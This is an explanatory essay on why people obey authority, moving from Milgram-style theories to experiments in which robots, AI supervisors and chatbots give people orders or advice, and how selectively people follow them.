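Dolinski and Grzyb proposed a different account in 2024, the avoidance conflict model. In it, the participant doesn't want to hurt the learner, but also doesn't want to harm the experimenter by spoiling his study. The participant can't avoid both, and the choice depends partly on which person is harder to let down at that moment.

One experiment tested this by placing the experimenter either in the participant's room or outside it, and doing the same with the learner, with 40 people in each of the four combinations. People obeyed more when the experimenter was in the room and less when the learner was. Milgram's telephone and hand-holding versions show the same pattern. In this account, the strain is part of the explanation, and *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* even includes conflict in its definition of obedience.

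Russell and Künstler's work, which Grzyb and Dolinski summarise, puts more weight on embarrassment. Milgram wrote that participants dreaded seeming arrogant or rude if they broke off to the experimenter's face. Künstler found that obedience averaged 11% in versions of the experiment where participants could stop without a direct clash with the experimenter, and 55% in versions where they could not. The versions differed in several ways at once, so embarrassment may not account for the whole gap, but it explains why participants who got their instructions by telephone lied about the shocks they were giving.

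The effect of the experimenter's presence does not rule out the other theories. Milgram would say that an experimenter has more authority over people in person, and Haslam and Reicher would say that people identify more easily with someone they can see. When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, some participants gave weaker shocks than they reported. These lies are more useful for testing the two theories, because someone who feels like the experimenter's instrument, or who wants the study to succeed, has little reason to sabotage it in secret.

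### Did people believe the shocks were real?

All of these theories assume that participants thought they were hurting someone. In his 1963 paper Milgram reported that, with few exceptions, they did. On average, they rated the pain of the last shocks at 13.4 out of 14. But in a later questionnaire covering many versions of the experiment, only 56% said they had fully believed that the learner was getting painful shocks. Another 24% had doubts but thought he probably was.

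In 2020, Gina Perry and colleagues published an analysis based on an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant Taketo Murata. In 18 of the 23 versions of Milgram's obedience experiment, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who had doubts. If doubt made it easier to continue, Milgram's figures overstate how many people would knowingly hurt someone on command.

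The doubts could also have come afterwards. Someone who has just given 450 volts has a good reason to remember suspecting a trick. One woman who went to the end wrote months later that her "mature and well-educated brain" had never believed in the shocks, but Milgram thought her behaviour at the time showed that she had. People who refused had no such reason to revise their memories, so this difference alone could produce the link that Perry and colleagues found. Participants also sweated and trembled, which is hard to explain if they were sure that nobody was being hurt. Disbelief probably explains some of the obedience, but we cannot tell how much from the questionnaires.

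### What hypnotised people did, and what pretenders did

Participants could also have believed that the shocks hurt while trusting that a university would not let anyone come to serious harm. In *Social Control in the Psychological Experiment* (1965), the psychologists Martin Orne and Frederick Evans showed how far such trust can go. They asked people to pick up a venomous snake, to take a coin out of fuming acid with their bare fingers, and then to throw the acid at an assistant. The researchers had taken hidden precautions, such as placing a sheet of glass between people and the snake and replacing the acid with a harmless liquid before the last task.

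Five of six hypnotised people did all of this. So did all six unhypnotised people whom Orne and Evans had told to pretend to be hypnotised. Several people who were neither hypnotised nor pretending also complied when the experimenter pressed them. The hypnotised group's compliance is therefore not good evidence that a hypnotist's command can override a person's fear and conscience.

The pretenders did everything the hypnotised people did, so hypnosis can't be what made people obey. Both groups were in a university laboratory with researchers they had reason to think responsible. Participants said afterwards that they had been confident nobody would get hurt, and they were right. The groups were tiny, so a small effect of hypnosis could have gone unnoticed. Everyone also heard an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that instructions have no effect. It does show that in a setting people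 trusted, a command that seemed to have extraordinary power over them worked no better than an ordinary one.

The same trust may help explain Milgram's results, including the fall in obedience when the experimenter gave orders by telephone. Gino obeyed to the end in that version, but he said he was nervous because the experimenter was not there, and that otherwise he would have let the experimenter decide whether to stop. With the experimenter away, nobody could step in if the learner was in danger, so participants had less reason to trust the laboratory.

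### If the experimenter is not human

Researchers have since run a Milgram-style study with a robot as the experimenter, and the explanations lead to different predictions about what people would do.

If Milgram was right, obedience to a machine should depend on whether it seems to hold a legitimate position in a hierarchy that includes the participant. He pointed out that a bystander at a parade does not turn left when the colonel shouts "Left face". People would therefore obey a machine that a laboratory or an employer has put in charge, but feel little pressure to obey the same machine elsewhere. Although Milgram defined the agentic state as carrying out another *person's* wishes, he also thought that people could treat a human institution as an impersonal force. One participant kept repeating "It's got to go on", as if nobody had designed the experiment. A machine might make that easier,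 since no human experimenter would be there to remind people that somebody had chosen to continue.

Engaged followership predicts that people will obey a machine if they believe in the purpose it serves, and that its rank will matter much less. People should obey a robot more when it runs a medical study than when it runs a pointless one, and more when it explains why the work matters than when it gives blunt orders.

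The avoidance conflict model gives the clearest reason to expect less obedience to a machine than to a human experimenter. A participant who thinks the machine has no feelings or plans has only the learner to worry about. Refusing a machine should also be less embarrassing, so obedience should fall at least as far as it did when the experimenter gave orders by telephone. But people might hesitate to disappoint a machine that seems to have a mind. If so, a humanlike robot should get more obedience than a box with a screen, even when both say the same words.

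If people obey because they trust the setting, they should follow a machine about as readily as a person, provided they believe that responsible humans are supervising it. Telling them that nobody is supervising should then reduce obedience more than replacing the human experimenter with a robot. If Milgram's participants obeyed partly because they doubted the shocks were real, a robot could increase obedience by making the scene look more staged. A high obedience rate would then be weak evidence that people would harm someone on a machine's orders.

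## Experiments in which a robot or AI gives the orders

Since 2013, researchers have tested some of these predictions by putting robots, animated characters and language models in charge of volunteers. Most of the experiments compared the machine with a human who gave the same directions. People usually obeyed the human more, but many still obeyed the machines, from a little under half of participants in some experiments to nine in ten in another.

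### Electric shocks on a robot's orders

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used the shortened Milgram procedure, which ends at the tenth switch, or 150 volts. A professor gave the orders to 20 people, and a humanoid robot gave them to another 20. In each group, 18 people (90%) pressed every switch. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the others refused at similar points. The two given orders by the professor refused at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two given orders by the robot both refused at the eighth.

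So most people will begin to hurt a stranger when a robot in a university laboratory tells them to. But groups of 20 are too small to show that a robot is as effective as a professor. With 18 of 20 people obeying the professor, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups, would have given a significant difference only if 11 or fewer of 20 (55%) had obeyed the robot. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 20 percentage points in the professor's favour to 20 in the robot's. The researchers would have needed about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 90% obedience with the professor to 78% with the robot.

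The task was also too easy to reveal much difference between a robot and a human, since 90% of people had gone this far for a human in the earlier Polish experiment. Even if people obeyed a robot and a professor equally at 150 volts, their obedience could differ greatly at 300, where people are more reluctant to continue.

### Boring work

Researchers at the University of Manitoba in Canada avoided the ethical problem by using a boring task instead of a painful one. They asked people to change the extensions of computer files from "jpg" to "png" by hand. The first batch had 10 files, and later batches had up to 5,000. Participants didn't know how many batches there would be, and the session ended after 80 minutes.

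*Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014) describes two experimenters. One was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat, and the other was a Nao, a 58 cm tall robot with a child-like voice. The researchers introduced the robot as having advanced artificial intelligence. When a participant tried to quit, the experimenter worked through four prods, from "Please continue. We need more data" to "The experiment requires that you continue". If the participant tried to quit again, the experimenter restarted from the first prod.

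In *Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013), 86% of participants continued to the end when a human gave the orders, compared with 46% when a robot did. The researchers had expected people essentially to ignore the robot, so the 46% surprised them more than the gap did. They concluded only that people were less obedient to "our particular robot" than to a human. That caution was sensible, because the human was a grown man in a lab coat and the robot was knee-high with a child's voice, so more than being a machine could explain the difference in obedience.

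The same laboratory then compared the Nao with a disc-shaped Roomba and a computer server that had lights and made sounds (Geiskkovitch, Seo and Young, *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*). Of 32 participants, 14 (44%) obeyed. A longer paper, *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016), reports obedience rates of 50% for the server, 46% for the Nao, 38% for the Roomba and 86% for a human. The human and Nao rates exactly match those in the first experiment and are probably the same data, so they don't count as a replication.

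Under the avoidance conflict model, people should have obeyed the humanlike Nao more than the server. These results don't show that, but the sample was so small that one or two participants could account for the differences between the robots.

Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, repeated the file task in Poland with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot. 75% of people obeyed the human and 63% obeyed the robot. Reliably detecting a 12-point gap would take about 230 people in each group, and few laboratory experiments with robots are that large.

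Effort differed more between the human and the robot than obedience rates did. According to SWPS University, where Maj's team is based, participants took an average of 23 seconds per file under the human and 82 seconds under the robot. They changed an average of 355 files for the human and 224 for the robot, or 37% fewer. These two comparisons don't fit together well, because people who took more than three times as long per file should have fallen further behind. A few very slow participants may have pulled up the average time. Either way, the obedience rate understates how much weaker the robot's authority was, because a participant who stays but barely works still counts as obedient.

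In experiments published in 2019 and 2021, Haring and colleagues found a much wider gap. They asked people to look for hostile targets in blurry radar images and timed how long each person carried on after a coach first urged them to continue. Military cadets continued for about 28 minutes with a human coach and 8 to 11 minutes with robots. Civilians continued for 21.5 minutes with a human and less than 10 with a robot. These robots kept people working for some time after they wanted to stop, but for much less time than a human did.

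### Embarrassment, exits and a staged fire

Schneeberger and colleagues (2019) compared a human instructor on a video call with an animated character on a screen. Each instructor gave people up to 18 increasingly embarrassing tasks, including galloping like a horse and putting a condom on a banana. About 45% of people completed all 18 tasks whichever instructor they had, and the two groups reported similar levels of stress and shame.

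In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams placed a robot guard at the exit of a building. About 60% of people followed its instructions, although nobody had told them it had any authority there. Those who complied thought the robot was less aggressive than the others did, which suggests that they trusted it more than they feared it. Obeying the robot may also have led them to decide it was harmless. It is hard to say whether 60% is high without knowing how many people would obey a human guard at the same door.

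In the best-known emergency experiment, Robinette and colleagues (2016) staged a fire and had a robot direct people to an exit. People followed it even after it had made mistakes in guiding them. Science in Poland reports that most people also followed the robot when it chose a dark room with no visible way out. This is more worrying than a high following rate, because the direction was visibly poor and following it suggests that people were not very selective about which directions they followed.

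But the fire was not real, and some participants may have suspected this. Even those who believed in it could have assumed that the researchers would not send them into danger, as Orne and Evans's participants did when they reached into what they thought was acid. That assumption would make following a robot into a dark room less reckless. People might also have thought that a robot built for emergencies could lead them to an exit they could not see. It would be useful to compare the robot with a human guide who made the same mistakes, because people in a hurry might follow anyone who seems to be in charge.

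### Unfair and charitable directions at work

AI systems are more likely to direct people at work than in a fire. Management researchers ran four online experiments with 1,701 people to test whether employees would follow an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor as readily as from a human one.

In the first experiment, 491 people played a human resources officer at a company that had to cut salaries. They recommended a cut of up to $5,000 for Jamie Williams, a single parent with a two-year-old child. Their supervisor was either Alex Davie, a senior specialist, or CompNet, an AI program, and would decide their promotions and pay. The supervisor then told them to cut the salary by $4,151, because single parents take more sick days. Participants gave a final figure, and the researchers calculated adherence as

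(final figure − first figure) ÷ (instructed figure − first figure).

A score of 0 means the person kept their original figure, and 1 means they adopted the instruction in full. The average was 0.31 for the human supervisor and 0.24 for the AI. At those averages, someone who began at $1,000 would end at about $1,980 with the human supervisor and about $1,760 with the AI. The gap was statistically significant but small, and people resisted most of the instruction whoever gave it.

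Nobody lost money in that scenario, but in the last experiment, 320 people believed they were setting a bonus of up to $1 for a real partner, supposedly an unemployed single parent. The supervisor told them to give 8 cents. Adherence was 0.40 for the human supervisor and 0.29 for the AI, so the gap remained when people thought the harm was real. But participants could earn up to 20 cents if the bonus they set matched how well the partner did on a task, and the supervisor presented the 8 cents as a prediction. Some people may have moved towards it because they thought it was accurate, which would be deference rather than obedience.

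The researchers also used a machine-learning method to look for people who responded differently. The gap was widest among those who said they generally follow their bosses without objecting. This result was exploratory, but it counts against the idea that someone who obeys people will obey machines equally.

Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, found that people were also more wary of an AI than of a human when the direction was a good one, which suggests that the gap isn't explained just by the unfairness of an instruction. In six scenario experiments in China, a human or AI manager urged employees to volunteer, walk for charity or give to people in need. The messages were closer to advice than to commands, and one told people they were free to choose, but the manager sending them also assessed the employee's work.

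On the same adherence measure, people advised to volunteer 416 hours a year scored 0.67 when the advice came from a human manager and 0.34 when it came from an AI. The difference was barely significant, and fell just short of significance once the researchers controlled for age, gender and familiarity with AI. Adherence was also higher with a human than with an AI for charity walking (0.64 against 0.45) and for donations to a colleague's sick child (0.72 against 0.47).

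So people followed the AI less whether it directed them to do harm or good. The two sets of experiments used different tasks in different countries, so selectivity can't be calculated from them. But they give no reason to think that people's reluctance to follow an AI supervisor protects them from its bad directions in particular.

### Perceived mind

Perceived mind is the extent to which people believe a source can think, intend and feel. In the first salary experiment, participants saw less mind in the AI than in the human, and those who saw more mind in their supervisor followed the instruction more closely. The link between perceived mind and compliance was only a correlation, so the researchers ran two more experiments in which they varied how much mind the supervisor seemed to have.

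| Supervisor | Perceived mind | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| *Changing the AI* | | |
| Ordinary human | 4.37 | 0.37 |
| AI with emotions, a human name and a human voice | 3.29 | 0.27 |
| AI without emotions, with a robotic voice | 2.47 | 0.27 |
| *Changing the human* | | |
| Human with strong empathy and foresight | 5.06 | 0.42 |
| Human with little empathy or foresight | 3.60 | 0.26 |
| AI with a robotic voice | 2.66 | 0.27 |

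Describing the AI as having more of a mind made no difference to adherence, but the human's whole advantage disappeared when he was described as having less of one. The researchers think perceived mind is an important part of the explanation, but their results only partly support this. The human described as having little empathy or foresight still seemed to have clearly more mind than the AI, yet people adhered to his instruction no more than to the AI's. That description also makes him sound like a bad manager, so people may have discounted his instruction because they thought he was incompetent, which has little to do with how they think about machines.

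In one experiment, Xu and colleagues also measured how much of a mind participants perceived in whoever gave the orders. The overall measure did not explain why people followed the human more. Only the part about thinking, planning and communicating did, and within that part, only the perceived ability to communicate.

### Worry about being judged

Xu and colleagues favour a different explanation, which psychologists call evaluation apprehension. They argue that people follow a manager's moral advice partly because they don't want the manager to think badly of them, and that people worry less about being judged by an algorithm. In a donation experiment with 250 people, participants reported less of this worry with an AI manager, but that reduction accounted for only about a tenth of the difference in adherence (0.04 of 0.35).

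Another experiment, with 272 people, directly varied the worry about being evaluated. Each participant had received a bonus of 10,000 yuan, and a human or AI manager recommended giving 5,600 of it to earthquake relief. The researchers told half the participants that the manager would evaluate everything they did, including the donation, and told the rest that it would evaluate only their performance, not the donation. When the donation counted, adherence was 0.72 for the human and 0.50 for the AI. When it did not, the researchers found no significant difference between the two.

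This is better evidence than the correlation, but it may not be about embarrassment. An employee whose donation will go into a personal evaluation report has reason to consider their career as well as the manager's opinion. The participants also only imagined the job and the money.

In the same experiment, adherence averaged 0.61 across human and AI managers when the donation counted and 0.26 when it did not. Adherence to the AI manager was 0.50 when the donation counted, about twice the average when it did not. Whether the manager's judgment had consequences therefore affected adherence more than whether the manager was a person or a program. If that holds in real workplaces, an employer could make up for much of an AI supervisor's weaker influence by giving it power over appraisals.

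### Making the machine seem human

If people follow humans more than machines because humans have minds and opinions, making a machine more humanlike should narrow the difference. The evidence for this is inconsistent. In the last experiment by Xu and colleagues, adherence was 0.72 for a human manager, 0.62 for an AI called Archie that introduced itself in the first person, and 0.42 for an AI called CyBer that was described in the third person. But the human name and voice in the salary experiments had no effect, and neither did the robot's humanoid body in Manitoba.

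Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) reports the opposite, that users may like a personable AI more but are more likely to obey one that sounds robotic. One possible explanation is that people want warmth from a manager who asks them to be generous but precision from a system that gives them instructions, though none of these experiments tested this directly.

### A rule from ChatGPT

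The largest recent experiment with a language model found no gap between obedience to an AI and obedience to a human. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026) gave 977 Americans an online task. Each person saw 20 coins worth 10 cents each, and one disappeared every second. They could press a button at any moment to keep the coins that were left, but the rule was to wait until a sign changed from minus to plus, which took 12 seconds. Following the rule cost at least $1.20 of a possible $2, and breaking it had no penalty and hurt nobody.

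The researchers told half the participants that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half that another user of the survey site had. Of those told it was ChatGPT, 64.3% followed the rule, compared with 63.9% of those told it was a person. Unlike the robot shock experiment, this one was large enough to support a claim of no difference. The researchers used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out any gap big enough to matter, with the threshold set at 6.7 percentage points. The confidence intervals lay inside that threshold.

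On an 11-point scale, participants felt less close to ChatGPT (3.9) than to other users (5.7). They were also less likely to say that the rule felt as if it came from a real person when ChatGPT was the source. Participants who thought one should follow rules, and who expected others to do so, were more likely to wait. Neither trust in the source nor attitudes towards AI explained who complied.

The human in this experiment was an anonymous stranger with no rank, so the result shows that ChatGPT had about as much authority as a source with little of it, not as much as a person in charge. In earlier work by the same team, compliance was also much the same whether the rule came from an experimenter, a political ally or an opponent. Many people in this task seem to follow a rule simply because it is the rule, regardless of who made it.

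A second project tested a language model as the experimenter. *When Humans Obey AI* presents a ten-item questionnaire that measures how far people see AI as a legitimate authority and defer to its instructions. In its final study, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o told participants to cheat in a dice game, and people with higher scores cheated more. This link is difficult to interpret because high scorers were also less agreeable and had more of the "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate others). Such people might cheat more without any instruction, and the chatbot may have given them an excuse for something they were already willing to do.

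### Where the human has the advantage

The size of the gap seems to depend partly on how the human appears.

| Task | How the human appeared | Result with the human | Result with the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shocks up to 150 volts | In person | 90% obeyed | 90% obeyed |
| Renaming files, Canada | In person | 86% obeyed | 46% obeyed |
| Renaming files, Poland | In person | 75% obeyed | 63% obeyed |
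| Searching radar images (cadets) | In person | 28 minutes | 8 to 11 minutes |
| Embarrassing tasks | On video | About 45% did all 18 | About 45% did all 18 |
| Cutting a single parent's pay | In writing, as the boss | Adherence 0.31 | Adherence 0.24 |
| Waiting for the sign to change | In one line of text | 63.9% obeyed | 64.3% obeyed |

The gap between obedience to humans and to machines was widest when a person stood in front of the participant and asked for more work. That fits the view that people obey partly to avoid letting someone down or making a scene. The gap disappeared when the human was on a screen or was only an anonymous name in the instructions, and it was small when the human existed only in writing but held power over the participant's career. The shock experiment doesn't fit this pattern, though it was too small and too easy to provide much evidence. The experiments also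 differ in so many other ways that comparing them can only suggest an explanation.

Physical presence appears to make people more likely to obey machines too. Bainbridge and colleagues (2011) found that people were more likely to carry out a robot's odd request, such as throwing a book in the bin, when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on video.

The evidence on rank is less clear. Milgram's account implies that people should obey a machine more when it holds a position of authority. Geiskkovitch and colleagues suggest that a robot's perceived authority may matter more than its body. But in a study of persuasion, Saunderson and Nejat (2021) found that a robot persuaded people to change their answers in attention and memory tasks more often when it acted as a peer than when it controlled the rewards and penalties. People may resent a machine that claims to be in charge, at least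 when they disagree with it about an answer.

### Are people obeying the researchers?

The people in these experiments may have been obeying the researchers rather than a machine. They knew that humans had designed the study, and they may have assumed the robot was passing on the researchers' orders. In the ChatGPT experiment, the order did come almost entirely from the researchers, who wrote both the rule and the instructions that announced it. After writing the rule, they asked ChatGPT 100 times whether it would impose it, and it answered yes 45 times.

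However, the objection can't explain the gaps in obedience between humans and robots. In the Manitoba experiment, the same researchers backed both the human and the robot, yet 86% of participants obeyed the human and 46% obeyed the robot. If people had cared only about the researchers' wishes, it should not have mattered whether a human or a robot passed them on. The researchers' backing could explain why as many as 46% obeyed the robot.

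Geiskkovitch and colleagues came closest to testing the objection that people who obey a robot are really obeying a human. They led some participants to think the robot was acting on its own and others to think a person was controlling it remotely. If the objection were right, people should have obeyed the remote-controlled robot more. The researchers found no such effect, and people protested less to the robot that seemed autonomous. This is only slight evidence against the objection, because the experiment had 32 participants and a researcher was watching remotely in every condition, so a human was involved even when the robot seemed autonomous.

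Similarly, in the ChatGPT experiment, people who received ChatGPT's rule had less sense of a real person behind it but followed it just as often. They could still have been going along with the researchers, who were equally involved in both conditions.

A better test would have the robot give orders that conflict with the wishes of the people behind it. Researchers could have a robot insist that a participant continue after the human in charge had said to stop, or could tell participants that the robot had departed from its program. If participants still obeyed, they would be deferring to the robot itself. The robot's influence might well collapse, as the experimenters' influence did when Milgram had two of them disagree.

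Even if the sceptic is right, the results apply wherever people know that an institution backs the machine, as in many workplaces. They are a weaker guide to how people treat a chatbot they consult on their own.

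## Experiments in which an AI gives advice

Someone who consults a chatbot at home usually wants advice and can ignore it with little consequence, so experiments on advice are a better guide to this kind of use than experiments in which a robot gives orders. They can also measure how selectively people follow advice, because researchers can have the machine deliberately give a wrong answer to a question that has a right one and count how often people accept it.

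### Trusting machines too much or too little

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how airline pilots used the automated systems in newer cockpits. They popularised the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. A pilot with this bias may miss a fault because the system didn't flag it, or act on a false alarm without looking at the other instruments. In simulators, pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, and some later remembered confirming signs that had not been there.

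Later experiments seemed to show the opposite. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues let people choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's, often their own. People who had watched the algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. Dietvorst's team called this algorithm aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues asked people to estimate things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then showed them some advice and asked for a final estimate. Participants moved further towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from other people, which Logg's team called algorithm appreciation.

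These results conflict less than their names suggest. Dietvorst's participants avoided the algorithm mainly after seeing it fail, whereas Logg's had no chance to see it fail. The alternatives to the algorithm also differed, which matters because people are more attached to their own judgment than to a stranger's. The type of question also matters. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that people tend to prefer algorithms for objective tasks and avoid them for questions that call for subjective or moral judgment.

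How often people follow an AI's advice can depend on the question, even when its accuracy is the same. In an experiment in Japan, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026, *More Isn't Always Better*) gave people advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time on every task. When the AI disagreed with them about a stranger's income, people switched to its answer 54% of the time. They switched 43% of the time when predicting whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again, and 33% when predicting whether a defendant would reoffend.

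People can also lose their aversion to AI advice. Knowledge at Wharton describes a study in which people who at first resisted a chatbot's ethical advice accepted it more after seeing the quality of its reasoning, which is roughly the reverse of Dietvorst's effect. Many researchers now study calibrated trust, which means trusting a system to the right degree. Selectivity is one way to measure it.

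### A chatbot that was secretly wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, including a small online repeat of the first. Each person answered seven questions designed to tempt them into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10.

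A chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside each question, and participants could consult it or ignore it. Instructions hidden from participants made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 could not. Those with access opened it for a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. The difference, their selectivity, was 12.9 points, much closer to the invented user Ana's 5 points than to Ben's 70.

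People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when it was set to be accurate and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. People with access rated their confidence at 77% on average, compared with 65% in the group without it. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot.

The 79.8% figure overstates how many people the chatbot misled, because many would have chosen the same tempting answer by themselves. The accuracy figures allow a rough correction. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, accuracy fell by 14.3 percentage points, although people opened it for only 52.8% of those questions. If the chatbot had no effect when people left it closed, every 100 consultations led to about 27 fewer correct answers (14.3 ÷ 0.528). People adopted about 80 wrong answers per 100 consultations,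 so in around 53 of those cases they would have been wrong anyway.

That is still a large effect. People rejected the wrong answer in about 20 of every 100 consultations, so at most about 47 (27 + 20) would have ended in a correct answer without the chatbot. The chatbot therefore misled people in more than half of the cases they would otherwise have got right.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly the other 7.1%. These figures don't show how much people thought. Someone could have checked the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing because their own intuition pointed the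 same way. But people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, which suggests that deference explains some of the results.

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per question. In the third, some people earned money for right answers and were told after each question whether they had got it right. The table covers only questions for which people opened the chatbot.

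| Experiment and condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points |
| Second, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points |

Under time pressure, people followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. The change in how selectively they followed answers was not statistically significant, but it would make sense, because a hurried person has little reason to doubt an answer that already feels right.

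### Payment, feedback and warnings

Payment and feedback made people much more selective about following the chatbot. One group received feedback and earned 20 cents for each correct answer, plus an entry in a $20 lottery. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback, and followed slightly more of its right ones. People's deference therefore depended partly on how much they cared about being right and what they knew about the chatbot's mistakes.

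But bad advice still misled people. On a question where nobody had the chatbot, payment and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. On questions where the chatbot was set to be wrong, they raised it from 30.7% to 45.5%. The wrong answers thus lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the paid group and about 12 in the unpaid group. The paid group probably rejected more wrong answers partly because they solved more of the questions themselves. The comparison is rough, since each person answered only one question without the chatbot.

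Shaw and Nave also introduced payment and feedback together, so we can't tell which mattered more. Feedback may have had a strong effect here because the chatbot was wrong half the time and participants could quickly see its mistakes. In ordinary use, someone who takes bad advice about a pension may not find out for 20 years.

Other evidence suggests that financial stakes by themselves make people more cautious. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people asked for AI advice much less often when money was at stake, and were more willing to withhold judgment. But having AI advice still made them less willing to admit they did not know, even when the advice was wrong. AI advice can therefore do harm by leading people to answer when they would otherwise have sensibly withheld judgment.

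Telling people where a system is likely to fail also seems to help. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 Americans to predict incomes, most of them with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw the system's confidence in each prediction, and others saw its past accuracy for similar people. Both kinds of information helped them judge when to follow the AI's advice. This is more practical than paying people to be careful, but it requires a system whose weaknesses have already been measured.

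### Several AIs at once

A user who doubts one chatbot can ask another. Tsuchiya and Baba tested how people respond to advice from different numbers of AIs, using 348 people who made 50 predictions each. Participants gave their own answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. The AIs were simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations written by GPT-4o. Because people answered first, the researchers could count how often participants changed their answers, which Shaw and Nave could not do.

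Advice from three AIs helped people a little more than advice from one. When people predicted incomes, their final accuracy was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. Predictions about speed dates improved by a similar amount, but predictions about reoffending did not improve significantly. Five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task.

Unanimous panels were especially influential. The table shows how often people gave up their own answer when they disagreed with a panel of three, or with its majority if the panel was split.

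| Prediction | Panel | Switched when the panel was right | Switched when the panel was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 90% | 79% |
| Income | Split | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Split | 31% | 25% |
| Speed dates | Unanimous | 59% | 68% |
| Speed dates | Split | 37% | 35% |

Unanimity made people more likely to accept advice, by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong. Selectivity, the difference between the last two columns, ranges from −9 to 11 points. The figures are averages across people, some of whom faced few unanimous mistakes, so small differences mean little. Still, there is no sign that people could tell when a unanimous panel was wrong.

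Giving more weight to a unanimous panel was reasonable, because the panels were right more often when they agreed. Agreement is stronger evidence when advisers make mistakes independently than when they tend to make the same ones, as chatbots trained on much the same text might. A single dissenting AI weakened the pressure, much as Milgram's participants stopped when his two experimenters disagreed. But when five AIs split three to two, people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

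### What people did with personal advice

In all of these experiments, the researchers set the questions. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) instead studied advice about people's own lives. The team, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of British adults. Most participants spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about a hobby or interest. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of the control group.

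The first number is less striking beside the control group's, where 59.5% reported following the chatbot's suggestions even after a casual chat about something like gardening. The chatbot gave this group advice too, though less of it. Discussing a personal problem raised the figure by 16 points.

That 16-point gap doesn't measure how much AI advice changes behaviour either. Some participants would have gone to the doctor or applied for a new job anyway. To find out how many, the researchers would have needed a group who thought about similar problems without advice. A group with human advisers would have shown whether it mattered that the advice came from an AI. Hobby advice may simply be easier to follow, since trying a new recipe takes less effort than confronting a manager.

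The figures also rely on self-reports, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have misremembered or given the answer that seemed expected. Like the studies of hallucinated commands, this one counted people who had followed advice, not the share of advice they followed. Someone who acted on one suggestion and ignored nine could truthfully report having followed the chatbot's advice.

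People did not seem to become much more cautious when more was at stake. Those with moderately serious problems were the most likely to follow the advice, but 62% of those with the most serious problems also said they had followed it. The researchers also used an AI system to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the advice was, and found no reliable link between these ratings and whether people followed it. That is worrying, but few conversations involved very high stakes. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people serious problems, and those who had them may have asked for different kinds of help.

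The researchers randomised whether the chatbot had details about the participant, such as their age and answers to a questionnaire. When it did, 77.7% of participants reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. Religious believers, younger people and experienced chatbot users were also more likely to say they had followed it. The researchers don't know what explains the result for believers, who may have asked about different things, so it doesn't establish a link between listening to God and listening to machines.

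Following the advice did not clearly make people better off. Immediately after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem reported lower well-being than those who had talked about a hobby. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who said they had followed advice reported larger gains in well-being than those who had not, but this was just as true in the hobby group. Motivated people may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better for other reasons.

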